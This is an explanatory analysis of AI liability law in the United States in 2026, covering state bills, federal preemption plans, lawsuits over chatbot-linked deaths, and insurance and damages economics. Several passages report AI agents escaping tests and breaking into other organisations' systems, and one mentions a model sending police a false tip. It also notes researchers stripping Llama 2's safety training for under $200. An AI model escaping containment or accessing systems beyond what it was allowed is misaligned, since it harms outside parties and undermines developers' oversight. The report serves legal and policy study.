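Bills in Illinois and California offered AI developers protection from lawsuits. Illinois shelved its bill in 2026, and California appears to have removed the protection from its bill before enacting it that September. Congress argued mostly about whether federal law should override state AI laws until the summer, when AI companies began disclosing that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Legislators from both parties then proposed making developers easier to sue, while the Trump administration said existing law was enough.

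### The shield OpenAI supported in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. The bill deals with "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. An AI model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either because somebody used it to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because it acted on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

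A developer would have owed nothing for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would have ended liability for negligence. A developer that never thought to test for an obvious danger could have kept its protection, because it wrote its own protocol. It would have had to follow that protocol only until it released the model, so neglecting the monitoring it had promised to do afterward would not by itself have ended its protection.

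The largest companies could have qualified with little extra work. A developer with a similar protocol would have met the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Agreeing to let a federal agency test its models would also have been enough.

Under SB 3444's threshold, a developer facing a large claim could have been better off if the disaster had been worse. If a careless developer's agent, acting on its own, had destroyed $900 million of other companies' equipment and data, the developer could have owed the full amount, but if the damage had reached $1 billion, it would have owed nothing. Under a damages cap, the defendant still pays up to the cap. The bill also set up no compensation fund and required no insurance, although Congress had provided for both when it limited the nuclear industry's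 liability in 1957.

OpenAI testified for the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes WIRED's report that the company had previously "largely played defense" by opposing bills that could make it liable. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill as "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). This exaggerates a little, because developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. But the legal scholars Munis interviewed also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies doing highly dangerous things. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators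 on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that the companies would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety rules, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for support.

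This explanation is hard to accept. The bill's first operative provision protected developers from liability, on the condition that they publish a safety protocol and report. A developer that published neither would not have broken any rule or faced a fine. Without the safe harbor, the bill contained almost nothing to support. Cunningham had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", which is unusually direct evidence of a liability bill's origin.

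The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). State senator Rachel Ventura had proposed the opposite approach the day after Cunningham introduced his bill. Her SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), set out rules for product liability suits against AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially changed a system would have been liable as if it were the developer.

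### The audit law Illinois passed instead

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July. It closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers.

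| | SB 3444 (shelved) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Suits over a catastrophe | Blocked unless the developer was reckless or intended the harm | Still possible under existing law |
| Safety plan | A condition of protection from suits | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year |
| Cost of ignoring the plan | Loss of protection, if it happened before release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
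| Effect of a federal law | The act would end if the federal rules overlapped | Developers can follow a federal standard instead, if it is at least as strict |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules to keep auditors independent. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report any important departure from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes the report with redactions and must keep a full copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

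SB 315 does not let injured people sue over a violation, but it expressly preserves their rights under other law. They can still bring ordinary tort suits, and the audits could make those suits easier to win. An audit report showing that a developer skipped its own safety tests would be good evidence of negligence. The law exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, but that exemption alone does not prevent a judge from ordering the developer to produce one in a lawsuit.

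Even the maximum fine for a repeat violation is only 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Audits may affect behaviour more through what they reveal than through the penalties attached to them.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. The Daily Herald reports that amendments delayed the main requirements from 2027 to 2028 and added a statement that private citizens cannot sue under the act. The changes followed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the Secure AI Project, a safety group, though the newspaper does not report who wanted which change. According to Munis, an earlier version that Anthropic supported, SB 3261, would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The enacted law has no such provision.

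OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. Transformer points out that industry opposition had removed an audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act the year before. By 2026 the two companies were willing to accept audits, but SB 315 gave injured people no new right to sue.

### California's certification bill

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given AI developers civil immunity for harms from certified systems. Under that version, from March 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as an affirmative defence, so a developer would have had to prove in court that it qualified.

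Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommended ten times the correct dose of a drug and a patient died. Under the bill, even strong evidence that the developer had been careless would not have mattered once the developer proved that the certificate covered the family's claim.

Certification gives a developer a good reason to improve a system before it causes harm, especially if the harm would be hard to prove later. But if developers can choose between private certifiers and pay their fees, a certifier that rejects too many systems will lose business to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A patient harmed by a chatbot has no influence over which certifier its developer picks.

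Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, backed the bill, which did not pass in 2025. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a revised version would change the kind of legal protection companies received, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). He also expected similar bills in other states. Connecticut's legislature passed one in May 2026, but it set up only a voluntary pilot programme.

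Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a framework for independent assessments of safety risks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a state system for certifying the evaluators. On these accounts, the law no longer gives a developer immunity in exchange for a certificate, so ordinary tort suits should survive. A developer could still show a jury a favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and the family in the chatbot example could then try to show that the assessment was poorly done.

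### Three plans to override state laws

In his December 2025 order, Trump asked his advisers to prepare recommendations for federal AI legislation, which the White House published in March 2026. The White House called on Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, and from penalising a developer because somebody else used its model to break the law. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

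Most ordinary tort suits would probably survive that plan, but suits over a criminal's use of a model to hurt people might not. If a terrorist built a weapon with a chatbot's help, the victims would probably accuse the developer of carelessly failing to prevent it. The developer could reply that making it pay damages would penalise it for the terrorist's conduct. Gun companies obtained similar protection from liability for other people's crimes in 2005, and victims' families took years to find a way around it.

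In June, a bipartisan House group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks. They could owe up to $1 million for each day they violated the safety requirements, whereas Illinois set a maximum of $1 million for an entire first violation.

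Trahan's office said the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state.

The draft's wording suggests that ordinary negligence suits would survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. A state law that created a special product liability claim against AI developers, like Ventura's bill in Illinois, would be at greater risk, since a developer could argue that a rule about defective designs regulates development.

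A preemption bill can limit lawsuits without mentioning them, and small differences in its wording can decide whether injured people keep their claims. In 2002 the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who sued an engine maker for not fitting a propeller guard after his wife fell from a motorboat and was fatally struck by the propeller. A federal law prevented states from enforcing their own laws and regulations on boat equipment, but the court let him continue, partly because the phrase "a law or regulation" did not naturally include tort duties. In 2008 the court ruled the other way on medical devices because the statute covering them overrode state "requirements", a word the court took to include tort duties.

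A third plan emerged in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. The bill would create a federal duty of care for the most advanced developers and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from people involved in the talks. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

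The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the bill's effect on tort suits was unsettled. A federal duty of care could help an injured person, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. But if only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also preempted state negligence law, that person would have no claim, so preemption could matter more to victims than the duty of care.

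### Break-ins by AI agents

In July OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors. Both motives are plausible, and after the hack OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking responsible.

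In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Google and OpenAI also disclosed that month that their models had broken into or probed other organisations' systems, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models.

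Four customers soon filed an antitrust suit claiming that the developers had illegally coordinated their slowdown. Whatever its merits, the suit shows why companies might prefer the government to impose a common rule.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Lau and colleagues list its main commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. None of these commitments provides compensation to people harmed by AI. Like the safety plans under SB 53, they could be used as evidence in a negligence suit, but breaking them would not by itself create a claim. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding safety bills.

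Some legislators wanted more than voluntary commitments. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senator Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Six days later, Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

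Trahan's June draft focused on what states should stop doing, while her October draft focused on how victims could recover from developers. The two are compatible, since a federal right to sue could replace some of what people lose when Congress overrides state laws. People could still bring ordinary suits under both October proposals, because each would add to developers' liability.

Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a shooting at Florida State University and wants a state law aimed at chatbots that take part in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that companies would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave factual, publicly available information. The Florida proposal and the White House recommendations differ on whether a developer should pay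 when a customer commits a crime.

### The administration's case for existing law

By October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, were arguing that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) also reports that Trump thinks the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

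There is a reasonable economic case for Bessent and Sacks's position. A regulator has to predict which precautions a developer needs, and may not know enough about a new technology to do so. Liability makes mistakes expensive but leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows the most about its own system. But this works only if victims can find the responsible company, prove their case and collect the money.

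The administration's other policies are also in tension with this argument. Most liability law is state law, and the White House wants to limit what states can do about AI. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's governor signed a replacement in May. The administration can consistently oppose that law and support ordinary negligence suits, but it would have to say clearly which state liability rules it wants to keep.

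Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough to deal with harm caused by AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was still unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

An invented break-in shows where the gaps could be. During a test, an AI agent enters a logistics company's servers, copies some files and leaves. The company spends $400,000 finding out what happened and resetting its systems. It never bought anything from the developer, so no licence limits its rights, but each of its possible claims has a weakness:

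- The federal hacking law lets some victims sue, but generally requires intentional unauthorised access. The developer did not intend the break-in, and a court may not attribute an agent's behaviour to it as intent. The law also bars suits under it for the negligent design of software.
- In a negligence suit, the developer could invoke the economic loss rule. The company would have a better argument if the agent had damaged its equipment.
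- Product liability has two problems here. The loss is financial, and the developer had not yet sold the model it was testing.

The Hawley-Murphy bill targets the first gap, and Trahan's draft could help with the second. Existing law can also help. Judges have extended negligence to new technologies many times, and California already bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The companies' disclosures could provide much of the evidence. The fairest criticism of relying on existing law is that courts may take years to settle these questions, and until they do, neither the developer nor the logistics company knows who would pay.

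The government was meanwhile using other powers. Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, after Anthropic reported another breach, the task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. A week later, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents and safeguards. These steps could uncover facts that help victims, but they do not give victims a right to compensation.

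### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes stricter state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own political committees.

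A New York Times analysis cited by Transformer found that Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's main backers, was the biggest donor in the 2026 midterms as of May, with $115.5 million. The firm has also been a major funder of cryptocurrency campaigns, so that total doesn't measure its spending on AI. Still, it is more than five times Anthropic's gift, so the opponents of stricter rules appear to have had a large financial advantage at that stage.

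Leading the Future supported members of both parties. In May it endorsed three Democrats in Congress, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres. Hoyle distanced herself from the group, then backtracked, which suggests its support could be embarrassing as well as useful. OpenAI also distanced itself from the group that month, although its president, Greg Brockman, was among the group's first backers.

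Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, was running for Congress in San Francisco against Saikat Chakrabarti. Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation, gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC opposing Chakrabarti. Abundant Future's backers also include Garry Tan, even though Y Combinator, which he heads, had organised start-up founders against SB 1047 two years earlier.

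These sums don't measure donors' influence on liability policy, because the groups cared about AI policy generally and candidates differ on many other subjects. Illinois passed its audit law with only five votes against it during the same campaign season, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that law, so its passage is a weak test of whether political spending can stop a bill the industry opposes.

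### What the companies have said

All five companies in the table signed the September accord. The table covers their other public positions and actions on liability and closely related laws.

| Company | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules | Testified for SB 3444, then rejected its shield. Supported SB 315. Altman suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks |
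| Anthropic | Asked California for more liability after a catastrophe and less enforcement before one. Supported SB 53 | Opposed SB 3444. Supported SB 3261 and SB 315. Drafted a federal bill that would preempt SB 53 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 and reportedly lobbied for the ban on state AI laws | Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown without matching his commitments |
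| Meta | Objected to responsibility for how others use its models, and reportedly lobbied for the ban on state AI laws | Funded political committees active in state elections |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047 | Sued over Colorado's AI law. Musk endorsed Amodei's call without matching his commitments |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the clearest positions on liability itself, but neither has been entirely consistent. OpenAI supported the shield, then disavowed it within about a month of that support becoming widely known. Anthropic opposed the shield, but in October it circulated a draft federal bill that safety advocates thought too weak.

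Under the draft described in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), independent evaluators would have assessed the most advanced models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could have asked a court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

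The draft set a high threshold for acting in advance, but its reported terms did not include the stronger liability Anthropic had supported in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had supported SB 1047, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

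## What AI companies can be made to pay for, and what that does to their incentives

Congress and most states have not passed liability laws for AI, so Americans harmed by it rely on general tort and consumer law. Families have sued over suicides, states have sued over companies' claims that their chatbots are safe, and a group of nonprofits wants a court to stop the development of the most advanced models. The best-known cases have settled or are undecided. Even plaintiffs who win can't collect more than a company has, which is a serious limit if an AI disaster could cost a trillion dollars.

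### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer started using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She argued that the app was defective because its chatbots posed as real people and as lovers, and that the developer was negligent in offering it to children.

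The developer replied that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to accept that "at this stage", according to MTSU's Free Speech Center. She did allow the developer to rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. She also held that the app was a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under this ruling, a parent can sue over a missing age check but not over an opinion a chatbot expressed.

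Conway let the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability go ahead. The judge dismissed the claim that the defendants intentionally caused emotional distress and all claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Google remained a defendant because of its alleged role in developing the technology. That could matter to any company whose model runs inside another company's product.

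Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or might lead to so many suits that lawyers "extinguish the AI industry".

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury tested the allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges don't have to follow it.

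Character.AI changed its app after Garcia sued. It first added suicide-prevention messages and reminders that the characters were not real, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with them. By then federal regulators and senators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably one of several causes of the ban.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

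Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI answered that Adam had misused the product, that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

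OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the suit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the parental controls, though these protect only teenagers whose parents set them up.

Other families soon sued too. The *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, lists seven new product liability suits against OpenAI that month. In February 2026, a judge ordered suits from several California counties to be coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026). This puts the cases before one judge, which lets families share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal documents.

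New suits have kept coming, including one filed in October 2026 over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The legal question behind all of them was still open when the families appeared in a San Francisco courtroom in November, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

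### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The state filed a civil suit in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes Florida's concerns as similar to those in the later suits, which share lawyers and long passages of text.

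The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Their evidence includes the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and OpenAI's pledge, which they say it broke, to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

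A state suing for deception has to show that OpenAI misled the public, but it usually doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Penalties can also add up quickly, as they did for Meta in New Mexico. OpenAI could argue that general statements about caring for safety are aspirations that can't be proved false, though that argument would be harder to make about an age rating. It has denied responsibility for the Florida State University shooting that helped prompt Florida's investigation. The claims were pending in nine state courts in October. OpenAI introduced its parental controls before any of these states sued, so the lawsuits can't have prompted them.

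### A suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They are asking for a court order to block further development of the most advanced models, but not for damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It cites break-ins by AI agents, a false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police, and executives' own predictions, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

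The companies have several plausible defences. The statute requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice, but the companies can dispute whether these nonprofits did so. They can also argue that legislators, not one county judge, should decide whether a national industry may continue. This second argument seems likely to weigh heavily even with a judge who believes the warnings. The case was three weeks old in early December, too recent to credit with any safety change.

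A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its risks in a filing called an S-1. Anthropic's S-1 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning protects Anthropic against investors who might later say they were misled. It would also make it hard for Anthropic to tell an injured person that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe.

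### Where suits are likely to fail

Proving causation will often be difficult. A suicide usually has several causes, so a defendant can point to earlier illness or trouble at home and school. The families have better records than most claimants, since a chat log shows exactly what the program wrote and when. The epilepsy case may be the easiest to prove, because a dosing schedule has a direct physical effect.

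Evidence that a chatbot helped with a weapon might still not be enough to hold its developer liable. Suppose an attacker had a 60% chance of succeeding alone and an 80% chance with the chatbot's advice, and the attack succeeds. The advice accounts for 20 of those 80 percentage points, so there is a 25% chance that the attack would have failed without it. Victims must usually show that the advice more likely than not caused their harm, so none of them could recover damages from the developer, even though its model made the attack a third more likely to succeed.

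Dividing blame between developer and deployer is a separate problem. Eastland notes that few precedents show who must pay when an agent misbehaves, and that both the developer and the user shape what it does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it should ask permission, and whether it can hand work to other agents. The law on human agents answers such questions, but Kolt doubts that its usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people can't interpret.

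Suppose Kolt's agent posts fake reviews that cost a competing shop $1 million, and the shop overcomes the usual obstacles to suing over a financial loss. The user says he never asked for fraud, and the developer says the user set an unrealistic target. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. In one of those states, if a jury puts 60% of the blame on the user and he has no money, the shop collects only $400,000 from the developer.

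Developers have a stronger defence when somebody deliberately misuses a model. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception dates from 1976, when California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A plaintiff could compare a chatbot that receives such a threat to the therapist. But OpenAI never agreed to treat anyone, and a duty to report might require it to monitor millions of private conversations.

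The misuse defence is weaker when the model produces the harmful content. Women have sued Elon Musk's AI company over sexual deepfakes of them that its chatbot Grok made at users' request. The company could have trained Grok to refuse those requests. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, combine all of these problems. Users can retrain them, and a manufacturer is often not liable for a danger that somebody else created by substantially altering its product. The best answer to that defense is that the developer could have foreseen the alteration. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, so a developer can hardly call such changes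 a surprise. But the developer has no log of what a model does on a criminal's own computer, and may be a foreign company or a volunteer with no assets to collect.

### A loss too large to pay for

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.05%. The precaution is worth $500 million to society (0.05% of $1 trillion). If the developer can pay only $100 billion, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof, the precaution is worth only $50 million to it (0.05% of $100 billion). It will therefore refuse to spend $200 million on the precaution, even under strict liability and with every victim certain to win.

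| Most the developer can pay | What the precaution saves it | Would it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | No |
| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $400 billion | $200 million | Just breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

A negligence rule improves the result a little, because a developer that takes the required precaution avoids its whole expected liability of $100 million (0.1% of $100 billion). The precaution still costs twice that amount.

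Shareholders can lose the value of the developer's future business only once, whether customers leave or a court takes the company's assets. If the $100 billion already includes that value, fear of losing customers doesn't close the gap. Managers may have other reasons to be careful, including their consciences and their own safety, but those reasons don't come from liability.

The $100 billion in the example is close to Anthropic's actual cash holdings, which the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) puts at about $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. In a bankruptcy, victims would probably have to share the cash with suppliers. If suppliers could claim even $200 billion and victims claimed $1 trillion, a proportional division would leave the victims about $109 billion. Google's parent earns more than $100 billion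 a year and could pay much more, so the same liability rule gives different developers different incentives.

### What insurers are doing

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for some of its policies, including those that cover directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

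Insurers worry particularly about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million, and it can set its prices accordingly. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive in the second.

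Insurance exclusions do not change who is liable. A clinic that loses its cover for AI may use it more cautiously, or ask the developer to accept the risk by contract. If the clinic does neither, an injured patient may win a judgment that nobody can pay.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI malfunctions with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with safety audits. The amounts insured are small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

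Anthropic's insurance would not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with writers whose books it had copied, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 warns that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. In the filing, Anthropic also says that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. For a developer in that position, caution hurts the business immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

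### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised OpenAI's Illinois bill, proposed a way round the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since a court can't collect after a catastrophe, it would make a developer pay punitive damages earlier, for the catastrophic risk it took when it caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement.

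In the $1 trillion example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the possible loss. At a probability of 0.1%, that is $900 million of expected harm that it would not pay for. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 5% chance of a near miss, such as a break-in by an AI agent that does $10 million of damage. To cover the missing $900 million, a court would award $18 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, because 5% of $18 billion is $900 million. If the precaution halves both risks, it now saves the developer about $500 million, which is almost exactly what it is worth to society.

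The award would be 1,800 times the actual damage and probably unconstitutional under current law. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy due process. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, let alone for harm that never happened. Legislation might strengthen the case for such awards, but it can't override these constitutional limits.

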